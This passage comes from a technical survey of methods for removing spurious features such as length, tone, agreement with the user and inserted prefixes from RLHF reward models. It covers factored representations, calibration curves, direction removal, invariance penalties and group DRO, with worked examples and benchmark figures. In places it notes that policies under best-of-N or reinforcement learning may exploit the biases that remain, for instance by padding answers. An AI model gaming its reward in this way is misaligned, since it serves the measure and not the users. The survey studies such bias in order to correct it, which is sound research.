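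On RewardBench, the method averaged 87.8%. An ordinary reward model with the same base model and training data averaged 84.7%, and the best competing correction averaged 87.0%. RM-Bench is more informative because it varies style separately from correctness. The better answer has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs, and the worse answer has it in the hard pairs. The corrected model ranked 90.6% of the easy pairs correctly but only 46.9% of the hard ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which did not use the method, scored 89.0% and 46.6%.

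Yet Ye and colleagues report near-zero correlations between their reward and length, tone and sycophancy on this benchmark. A model that did not rely on style should do about equally well on easy and hard pairs. The correlations evidently do not reflect a large remaining bias, perhaps because they pool responses across prompts, or because the model relies on an unmeasured aspect of style, such as formatting.

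### Separating the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate spurious information from the rest inside the network. Their method does not require a measurement of length or anything else, although they test it on named features. It works as follows:

1. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h$.
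2. An encoder splits $h$ into a part meant to determine the reward, $z^c$, with 128 numbers, and a part meant to hold everything else, $z^{nc}$, with 512.
3. The reward head reads only $z^c$.
4. A second head, the adversary, tries to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder learns to make this prediction fail.
5. A decoder reconstructs $h$ from both parts, which discourages the encoder from simply throwing information away.

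The full objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, heads}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda^c\mathcal{L}^c_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda^{nc}\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss using $z^c$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the same loss using the adversary's prediction from $z^{nc}$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error. The two KL terms penalise departures from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information each part can carry.

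The objective separates information that predicts the label from information that does not, so it is not obvious why it should remove a spurious feature, which does predict the label in training. For example, if longer responses usually win in the training data, length helps to predict people's choices. The adversary then pushes the encoder to take length out of $z^{nc}$, and the decoder pushes it to keep length somewhere, which leaves only $z^c$.

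Yang and colleagues prove that the intended separation is possible, but their proof requires data from several environments in which the spurious features vary enough, and a representation whose distribution stays the same across those environments. Their training objective does not use environments, so the theorem does not show that the trained model achieves this separation, and any evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

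In the length test, the team sorted correct solutions to mathematics problems into bins by length, averaged the rewards in each bin and took the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation was 0.03 for the factored model, 0.09 with the MMD penalty and 0.12 with ODIN. Without the adversary it rose to 0.13, so the adversary mattered, though this result doesn't show why. Because the test pools different problems, it would miss a length bias masked by differences between them.

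In the training data for the inserted-prefix test, 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones had the added prefix "Sure, here is the response:". In the test data, 30% of each had it. The table shows accuracy on this test and on ordinary mathematics pairs. "Familiar" pairs come from the same datasets as the training pairs, and "unfamiliar" ones come from other datasets.

| | Ordinary training | ODIN | MMD penalty | Factored |
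|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar | 67.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, unfamiliar | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue with prefix, familiar | 59.2% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue with prefix, unfamiliar | 53.9% | 57.5% | 57.9% | 61.2% |

On familiar dialogue, the ordinary reward model scored 70.6% without the prefix and 59.2% with the prefix inserted. If the insertions were independent, 42% of test pairs had the prefix on only one side, where it pointed to the right response half the time. A model that always followed the prefix in those pairs and scored 70.6% on the rest would score about 62% overall, which suggests that the ordinary model followed the prefix in almost all of those pairs. The factored model fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

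Yang and colleagues also checked that the reward still responded to quality. Every correction should have to pass this check, since a reward that gave all responses the same score would pass any test of invariance. They took correct solutions and changed only the final answer to a wrong one. The factored reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward. The extra parts increased training time only slightly, from 6.2 hours to 6.5.

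### Subtracting a fitted curve

Someone who has downloaded a reward model, or spent weeks training one, may prefer to correct the scores it already gives. Huang and colleagues do this in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) by estimating the typical reward at each length and subtracting it. They use LOWESS, a standard method for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points. For each response, LOWESS takes a fixed fraction of the dataset with the most similar lengths and fits a straight line to their rewards. A response at distance $d$ gets the weight

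$$w = \left(1-\left(\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^3\right)^3$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the distance to the furthest response included. The height of the line at the response's own length is the typical reward there. The procedure then repeats the fit, giving less weight to responses far from the curve and none to those more than six times the median distance from it. The corrected reward is

$$r^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(\ell)$$

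with $\hat r(\ell)$ the height of the curve at length $\ell$. A curve can capture a reward that rises up to 300 tokens and then levels off, which a fixed penalty per token cannot.

Over a short range, the curve is close to a straight line. Suppose it rises by 0.003 per token, and a prompt has two answers, one of 500 tokens with a reward of 2.1 and one of 300 tokens with a reward of 1.6. Leaving out a constant that affects both equally, the corrected rewards are

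$$2.1 - 0.003\times 500 = 0.6, \qquad 1.6 - 0.003\times 300 = 0.7$$

The shorter answer now ranks first. The predicted chance that people prefer the longer one drops from 62% to 48%.

That flip is correct if the extra 200 tokens are padding, but it may be an error if they add something the user needs. The same slope of 0.003 applies in both cases because it was fitted to all the responses. The fit attributes to length the effect of anything that tends to come with it, including better content.

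Counterfactual pairs can help because they estimate the effect of padding alone. If padding an answer by 200 tokens raises the reward by 0.2, the slope due to padding is 0.001 per token. The corrected rewards are then 1.6 and 1.3, and the longer answer still ranks first. The order flips only if the slope exceeds 0.0025, the gap in reward divided by the gap in length. A developer can apply this correction to a sample of pairs, find those whose order flips, and have people judge them. If people usually prefer the original order, the correction is too strong.

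The fitted curve also mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. In the earlier example of misleading pooled correlations, a line fitted to the four answers has a slope of +0.0028 per token, even though the longer answer to each prompt scores lower. Subtracting that line increases the longer answer's disadvantage from 0.20 to 0.48.

Something like this happened when Fein and colleagues applied the calibration to their five reward models. On general instructions, the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B went from +0.09 to −0.23. On school mathematics, the same correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B went from +0.03 to +0.15. The second change would make sense if harder problems have longer solutions and lower rewards, because the fitted curve would then slope downwards and subtracting it would favour longer responses. Fitting the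 curve to differences within each prompt would avoid this, but it requires several responses per prompt.

### Removing a direction inside the network

Fein and colleagues' own correction also works on a finished reward model, but it changes the network's internal state instead of the score. They had a language model expand correct mathematics solutions to two or three times their length. They then recorded $h$, the last internal state before the reward head, for the long and short versions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. The correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

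$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}\|}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the length direction completely, so the reward head can no longer use it. The developer therefore does not need to know whether the reward model favours or penalises length. The table shows how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

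| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |

The four newer models, which had penalised padding, mostly recovered and lost almost nothing on concise answers. DeBERTa fell to slightly below chance on both kinds, which suggests its 83.7% came almost entirely from length.

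Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does not significantly harm performance, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. Its pooled correlation with length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 because the correction had removed a penalty on long answers, so a developer who looked only at that correlation would wrongly think the correction had failed.

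This method removes more of the reward head's response to quality when the quality direction is more closely aligned with $p$. Suppose the head reads quality along a single direction whose cosine with $p$ is 0.3. Removing $p$ leaves $1 - 0.3^2$, or 91%, of the head's response to quality. With a cosine of 0.8, only 36% is left. Removing the length direction could also remove quality, because the instruction for expanding the solutions asked for more explanation and context as well as more words. For general instructions, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 ordinary responses to each prompt. Those responses may also differ in quality, so a direction built this way is less trustworthy than one built from controlled rewrites.

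Agreement with the user seems to be a case of strong overlap. Removing the agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced the share of BigBench questions on which it accepted a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the share of its own mistakes that it fixed when given a correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, removing the direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B raised its rate of accepting wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

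The correction worked better for expressions of uncertainty. Before it, Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always scored direct answers above hedged ones on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, whether or not it ranked the answers to the question correctly. Afterwards, it scored the direct version of a correct answer higher 65.4% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and 33.7% of the time on questions where it didn't. Removing the general penalty for hedging revealed some information about the model's reliability.

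Removing only part of the direction can be better when a feature is partially informative. Fein and colleagues added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the level a reward model preferred correlated with correctness. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation was 0.27 without a correction, 0.33 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.10 with $\alpha = 1$. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, it rose from 0.18 without a correction to 0.39 with $\alpha = 1$, then fell to 0.01 with $\alpha = 1.5$. A developer can choose $\alpha$ in the same way for length, using fresh human labels from each main type of prompt.

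One direction does not always capture a feature. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell long answers from short ones from a model's internal state, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the information about length. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770. The developer of such a model would have to remove several directions, and each removal could reduce quality.

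Corrections made after training are practical because a developer can adjust or undo them in minutes. Like corrections made during training, they still need to be tested under best-of-N or reinforcement learning, which may exploit whatever features remain.

### When nobody can name the feature

Correcting for an unnamed feature requires some other way to tell the spurious part from the rest. Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden variables, some spurious and some not, jointly produce the text. They prove that under certain conditions a model can recover the variables that are not spurious. As with the theorem by Yang and colleagues, the guarantee holds only under those conditions, which are hard to check on real preference data.

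Prompt reconstruction, a method from April 2026, is based on the idea that it should be possible to work out what the user asked from an answer's real content, but not from general padding, emojis or a confident tone. The reasoning is similar to that behind RRM's use of responses borrowed from other prompts. Both methods can miss agreement with the user, because it depends on the prompt. Prompt reconstruction could also favour an answer padded by repeating the question.

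In May 2026, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to this problem. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people can often describe what a feature responds to. A developer can look for features that raise the reward, decide which ones should not, and weaken those. This can reveal a bias nobody had thought to test for, but someone still has to name the feature before removing it, and the objection about overlapping directions also applies.

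Preference pairs from a single source are not enough to tell whether annotators are swayed by length or are noticing something useful that the reward model misses. Comparing annotator groups or domains where length predicts preference to different degrees can provide some evidence.

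## Training for relations that hold across annotator groups and domains

Suppose the response with a stock opening phrase wins 90% of the time in one annotator pool and 80% of the time in another. The phrase predicts the label well in both, so a reward model trained in the ordinary way on the combined data will learn to favor it. But the difference between the pools suggests that the relation depends on who is judging, and it may change again at deployment. Invariance methods try to base the reward only on relations that stay the same across environments, such as annotator pools or domains. The developer needs environments in which the phrase's relation to the label differs, but doesn't need to have noticed the phrase.

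### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, but the animal's shape identifies it in both. Researchers usually mix the two sets before training, which loses the information about which link varies between countries.

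Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), where "risk" means expected loss, aims to learn a representation of the data for which the same final predictor is best in every environment. Solving this exactly requires running one optimisation inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, instead multiplies the model's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalises the model if changing $w$ would reduce the loss in any environment.

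Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, write this penalty for a yes-or-no classifier. It carries over to preference pairs if the difference in reward replaces the classifier's score. Let $\Delta r$ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and let $\mathbb{E}_e$ average over the pairs from annotator pool $e$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\mathbb{E}_e\log\sigma(\Delta r), \qquad d_e = \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\Big(-\mathbb{E}_e\log\sigma(w\,\Delta r)\Big)\Big|_{w=1} = -\mathbb{E}_e\big[(1-\sigma(\Delta r))\,\Delta r\big]$$

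and the training objective is

$$\sum_e \big(\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda\, d_e^2\big)$$

A negative $d_e$ means that larger reward differences would fit pool $e$ better, and a positive one means that smaller differences would.

For example, a reward might depend only on which response is longer, with a gap of $\delta$ in favour of the longer one. People choose the longer response 80% of the time in pool A and 60% in pool B. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each pool gives $\delta = 0.85$, which predicts 70%. This gap is too small for pool A, where $d_e = -0.085$, and too large for pool B, where $d_e = +0.085$. Only $\delta = 0$ makes both values zero, so a strong penalty removes length from the reward. But if people in both pools choose the more accurate response 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10 in favour of that response fits both pools and incurs no penalty.

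### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler penalty called V-REx, which pushes the losses in different environments towards each other. With $m$ annotator pools and the Bradley–Terry loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ in each, the objective is

$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m \mathcal{L}_e + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{L}_1,\dots,\mathcal{L}_m)$$

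Compare two reward models, one of which relies on length:

| | Loss in pool A | Loss in pool B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on length | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.0225 |
| Steadier | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.0001 |

Ordinary training selects the model that relies on length because its average loss is lower. The steadier model is selected once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.04/0.0224$, or about 1.8. Krueger and colleagues add the variance to the sum of the losses instead of the average, which doubles the threshold to about 3.6 with two pools, so a published value of $\lambda$ can't be reused without checking which form it belongs to.

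The steadier model is much worse in pool A. V-REx is designed to allow this because deployment may differ from the training pools more than the pools differ from each other. Suppose the users differ from pool A in the same way as pool B does, but twice as much. Extrapolating linearly gives a loss of 1.00 for the model that relies on length and 0.62 for the steadier one. Group DRO does not cover such cases because it minimises the loss on the worst mixture of the training pools.

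### Biases that the pools share

Both penalties fail if the pools share the bias. When annotators in both pools choose the longer response 70% of the time, a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of the longer response fits both pools. The loss is 0.61 in each, so both penalties are zero and the reward model still scores longer responses higher. This could easily happen with two pools from the same crowdwork site that follow the same instructions. Adding experts may not help, since the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also favoured longer documents.

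Splitting one pool at random doesn't create useful environments, because both halves have the same bias. If the pool is instead split by outcome, with the pairs that the longer response won in one environment and the rest in another, length will look unstable. But if accurate answers tend to be longer, accuracy will look unstable too. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that dividing data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the relation that the method is meant to find.

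### Careless annotators

Their theory requires the relation between the true causes and the average label to be the same in every environment, but the amount of noise may vary. For a numerical target such as temperature, extra noise can scatter the measurements without moving their average. In simulations of this kind, Krueger and colleagues found that IRM worked and V-REx did poorly when the noise differed between environments.

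IRM loses this advantage with preference labels, because a label has only two values and careless choices therefore change its average. Suppose everyone judges on accuracy alone, but people in pool A choose the more accurate response 90% of the time, while hurried people in pool B choose it 70% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap between the two responses is 2.20 for pool A and 0.85 for pool B. If the same gap $\delta$ is used for both pools, their losses differ by $0.2\,\delta$. Both penalties therefore push the reward for accuracy towards zero, as they did with length. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), which applied IRM to classifying toxic comments, raises a similar concern about unevenly distributed label noise.

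Giving each pool its own reward scale would disable the IRMv1 penalty, which tests only whether the scale is right. It is better to check the pools before training. Random carelessness shrinks the weights on all features by roughly the same factor, so a developer can have both pools judge the same pairs, fit a regression to each pool's choices and compare the ratios of the weights. If the weights on accuracy and length are 1.0 and 0.5 in pool A and 0.6 and 0.3 in pool B, pool B is probably just less careful. If they are 0.6 and 0 in pool B, length matters less to its annotators, and the pools may be useful as environments.

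Even the simplest comparison between annotator pools needs a fair amount of data. Distinguishing a pool that chooses the longer response 60% of the time from one that chooses it 50% of the time takes about 390 pairs per pool, and more if each person labels many pairs.

### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance in the training environments carries over to all valid environments if there are more than

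$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently varied training environments. Here $d$ is the number of input features and $r$ is the rank of the learned representation, roughly the number of independent directions that it keeps. If a reward head reads 4,096 numbers and the representation keeps half of the directions, the guarantee requires more than 2,050 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. They have no corresponding guarantee for neural networks.

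With only a few pools, several rewards may satisfy the penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss can still do badly in a new environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM penalty because it is invariant on most of the training data. It behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else, including on test data far enough from the training data. For a reward model, such data could include the unusually long responses that appear after optimisation.

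A pool's average can also hide opposite errors. A reward might give length too much weight on factual questions and too little on how-to requests, and the two errors would cancel in $d_e$. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving difficult examples more weight within each environment, in both the loss and the penalty. In the paper's hardest synthetic test, worst-group accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% when the extra weight applied only to the loss. The method was not tested on preference data.

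### Results on standard benchmarks

The best-known success is on a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table gives the accuracies that Krueger and colleagues report.

| | Training | Test |
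|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Both methods nearly match a model trained without colour, but Krueger and colleagues mark some results in this comparison as tuned on the test set. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that the original version of IRM worked on these digits only if the penalty's weight jumped about 200 to 300 steps into training. Adding batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values, made the timing matter much less.

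*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, tuning each the same way. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, performed as well as the best of the others. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of these datasets and chose its settings without using test data. On the coloured digits, ordinary training scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. On each of the other three datasets, no two methods differed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

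Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. This matters for $\lambda$ because tuning it on held-out pairs from the training pools would usually give zero, since the biased reward predicts those pairs best. A developer could instead choose $\lambda$ on a pool left out of training and measure the result on another, which requires at least four pools because training needs at least two. The comparison should also include ordinary training with the pools balanced, since the benchmark results give no reason to expect V-REx to beat it.

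### Evidence from language models

There seems to be no published test of IRM or V-REx on a language reward model with annotator pools as environments. The closest evidence comes from Karlekar and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on language models' internal states. A reward head usually works the same way, by taking a weighted sum of the values in the model's last internal state.

One task was to recognise harmful requests, with direct requests as one environment and requests disguised by role-play or similar tricks as the other. Another was to tell singular subjects from plural ones, with simple and complex sentences as the environments. In the training data, the environment matched the label 95% of the time. The table gives accuracy after the team reversed this correlation, and includes the test in which V-REx improved most over ordinary training. The last column is for the team's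 method, CARE, which learns one direction shared by all environments and a separate correction for each.

| | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx | CARE, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, singular or plural | 31.3% | 34.1% | 41.5% | 82.6% |
| Ministral-3B, singular or plural | 7.2% | 9.2% | 7.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-2B, harmful requests | 46.5% | 47.5% | 47.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests | 37.2% | 30.7% | 40.8% | 51.5% |

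The poor results for IRM and V-REx are not very surprising. If the two labels are equally common, a classifier that recognises only the environment is right 95% of the time in both environments. Its losses are equal and the same scale suits both, so neither penalty discourages it. This is another case of the shared-bias problem, and the results provide little evidence about pools that rely on a feature to different degrees.

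A third task used statements about eight demographic groups, with each group treated as an environment and one making up 65% of the training data. The test sets were each dominated by one of the other groups. Across them, the IRM and V-REx penalties lowered one GPT-2 classifier's average score from 61.0% with ordinary training to 55.2% and 58.5%, respectively, but raised Ministral-3B's from 72.6% to 74.6% and 75.6%.

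In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, now describes the evidence that it improves on ordinary training as "limited". He argues that a label carries too little information to show which relation a model has learned, and a preference label carries at most one bit. He suggests instead comparing a language model's written reasoning across contexts, which may reveal the cue the model relied on if the reasoning is faithful.

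### Invariance in the policy

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought the idea into RLHF, but constrained the policy and trained the reward model as usual. Their method finds the groups automatically, using a classifier that divides the policy's responses into two groups whose average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible. This step alternates with training the policy to raise the overall return while reducing that difference. For the group with lower returns, the method also relaxes the penalty on moving away from the starting model.

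Human judges compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy trained this way with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the usual penalty. On harmful prompts, the new policy won 38.7% of comparisons and lost 25.8%. On requests for help, it won 28.5% and lost 10.8%. The rest were ties. When GPT-4 judged the responses to harmful prompts, the new policy won 40.4% and lost 25.9%. A policy trained without the group term won 31.1% and lost 30.1%, so that term accounted for most of the improvement.

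These results don't show that the method corrects a biased reward. If the reward model overrates long answers, a policy could equalise the returns by padding its answers in both groups. The Bradley–Terry loss also doesn't determine the overall level of reward for each prompt, so part of the difference between the groups may be arbitrary.

Developers could infer groups for reward-model training in a similar way, by searching for the division of the preference pairs that most increases an invariance penalty. If an ordinary reward model relies on length, the pairs it gets wrong will often be those in which the shorter response was preferred, so they form a useful environment. But that group will also contain mislabelled pairs, so the relation between real quality and preference would differ between groups, and the penalty would discourage the model from relying on quality.

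*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies an invariance penalty to the reward itself in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The method treats each expert as an environment and assumes that all the experts pursue the same goal with small personal variations. In simulated control tasks, policies trained on the resulting rewards did better after the physics of the simulation changed. A common goal is a reasonable assumption for experts who demonstrate how to walk, but less so for people who judge advice.

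### Matching domains without new labels

Sometimes a developer has labels in one domain and only unlabelled responses in another. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train for this case with a method called DIAL. A second output on the reward model, the critic, learns to give labelled source data higher scores than unlabelled target data. The language model learns to make the two sets indistinguishable to the critic, while the reward head learns from the source labels. With $h$ for the model's internal state and $c$ for the critic, the objective is

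$$\min_{\text{model, reward}}\ \max_{c}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}} + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[c(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[c(h)]\Big)$$

Another penalty stops the critic's scores from changing too steeply. The bracketed expression then approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other.

Wu and Choudhury tested it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained on English answers from Reddit and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as that of a model trained on labels in the target language. When the shift was from cleaned-up text to ordinary internet writing, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%. When it was from short arguments to long essays, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.508 to 0.556, but a simpler method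 that also trained the model to generate the chosen responses reached 0.562.

DIAL can help when the text in a new domain looks different but people there have the same preferences. The translation test guarantees that preferences stay the same, because the translated pairs keep the labels of the English originals. If the target users prefer shorter answers, DIAL cannot detect this because it has no labels from them. If length has the same distribution in both domains and only its relation to preference reverses, the critic cannot detect the change.

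Matching can also remove useful information. If the target responses contain more factual errors than the source responses, the critic can use the errors to tell them apart, so training pushes the model to remove information about those errors from its representations. The theory behind DIAL does not rule this out. It bounds the error in the target domain by the source error plus a multiple of the distance between the two sets of texts, assuming that one true reward applies to both. But training changes only the distance between the internal representations, and bringing those together does not ensure that the same representation deserves the same reward in both domains.

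### When the groups want different things

Invariance is a sensible goal if the pools differ because of how they were recruited, instructed or paid, but not if their members want different things and the deployed model should respond to that. In the earlier example of drug-dose questions, experts usually preferred the technical answer and other people usually did not. A strong penalty would make the reward independent of how technical an answer is, which suits neither group. Not having to name the feature is a disadvantage here, because the penalty cannot distinguish this difference in preference from a difference in length bias.

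For this reason, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF would be risky to use as environments. Annotators tend to favour responses that answer the request in the helpfulness part, but to mark them down in the harmlessness part. Unless the reward model can infer from the prompt which aim applies, the penalty would push it towards giving answers and refusals similar scores.

Developers can check whether two annotator groups differ in taste or only in how they judged by asking both to judge the same pairs again with more time, a checklist or verified facts. A difference that disappears probably came from the way they judged. One that persists, and that people can explain by what they need from the answer, is more likely to be a real difference in taste. For questions about what ought to happen, Lopez-Paz also recommends methods that preserve the variety of views instead of keeping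 only what they have in common.

CARE's structure suggests a compromise for reward models:

$$r_g(x,y) = (w_0 + w_g)^\top h(x,y), \qquad w_0^\top w_g = 0$$

Here $w_0$ is the direction shared by all groups and $w_g$ is the correction for group $g$. The developer would use $w_0$ alone for an unknown user and add $w_g$ for a user known to belong to group $g$, such as a doctor. But the correction can learn artefacts in a group's labels as well as the group's preferences. In the Gemma test on harmful requests, accuracy under the reversed correlation fell from 81.5% with the shared direction alone to 43.4% with the corrections added. A developer should therefore test each group's correction on new labels from that group, collected under better conditions than the original ones.

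## Training for the worst case

Invariance penalties are meant to make a reward model rely on relations that hold in every environment. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the developer instead specifies a set of distributions that the model might encounter, and training minimises the loss on the worst one. The result depends almost entirely on which distributions are in the set.

### Group DRO with length groups

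In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of some known groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. With $\mathcal{L}_g$ for the average Bradley–Terry loss in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_r\ \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_g(r)$$

To keep a reward model from favouring length, a developer can split the preference pairs into two groups, one where people chose the longer response and one where they chose the shorter. Rewarding length for its own sake lowers the loss in the first group and raises it in the second, so the worst-group loss is lowest when length has no effect on the reward. The reward can still depend on accuracy, because people tend to choose the more accurate response in both groups. Group DRO can therefore use groups split by which response people chose, although these groups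 would be risky as environments for an invariance penalty.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that jumping to the worst group at every step could make training unstable. They keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and raise it gradually:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_{g'}}}$$

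Suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and the step size $\eta$ is 1. The loss is 0.3 where the longer response won and 0.9 where the shorter one won. The exponentials of these losses are 1.35 and 2.46, so the new weights are about 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.23 and 0.77. After each weight update, the reward model takes a training step on the weighted loss. The model must not receive the group as an input, because it could work out which response won from the group and the two lengths.

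Lowering the loss on the worst group usually raises it on the other group. Suppose reward model A ranks 90% of pairs correctly when the better answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter, while model B ranks 78% and 72% correctly. If the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs, A's overall accuracy is 80% and B's is 76.8%. If it is longer in half of them, A's accuracy falls to 65% and B's to 75%. The two models are equally accurate when the better answer is longer in about 73% of pairs.

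B always beats A on worst-group performance, even if the share at deployment is certain to stay near 80%. With about 300 fresh labels, the developer could estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. If the plausible range is 75% to 85%, A is better throughout it, and the developer should consider only mixtures in that range when comparing worst cases.

### Memorised and mislabelled pairs

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification tasks, each with a known misleading cue. In bird photographs, water birds usually appeared against water. In celebrity portraits, hair colour correlated with gender. In sentence pairs, words such as "never" often appeared when the sentences contradicted each other, because crowdworkers tended to use such words when writing contradictions. Each combination of cue and label formed a group.

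With standard settings, group DRO did little or nothing on two of the tasks. Worst-group accuracy on hair colour was 41.1% with or without it. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, including those in the rarest groups, so all the training losses were close to zero and group DRO had no badly fitted group to emphasise. It worked once the team stopped training early or strongly penalised large weights. The table gives results after tuning all the methods.

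| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary → group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% → 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% → 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% → 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling, which draws the same number of examples from each group, achieved most of the gain on two tasks and none on the third. Because it is simple, it is worth running as a comparison when trying group DRO on preference pairs.

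Memorisation is likely to cause the same problem in reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models memorised training pairs in which length did not predict the preferred response. Those pairs would have low training losses, so group DRO would stop emphasising them even though the model still relied on length for new pairs. Training for a single pass over the data helps. Sagawa and colleagues also suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune, because small groups are easier to memorise. This raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 84.6% to 90.5%.

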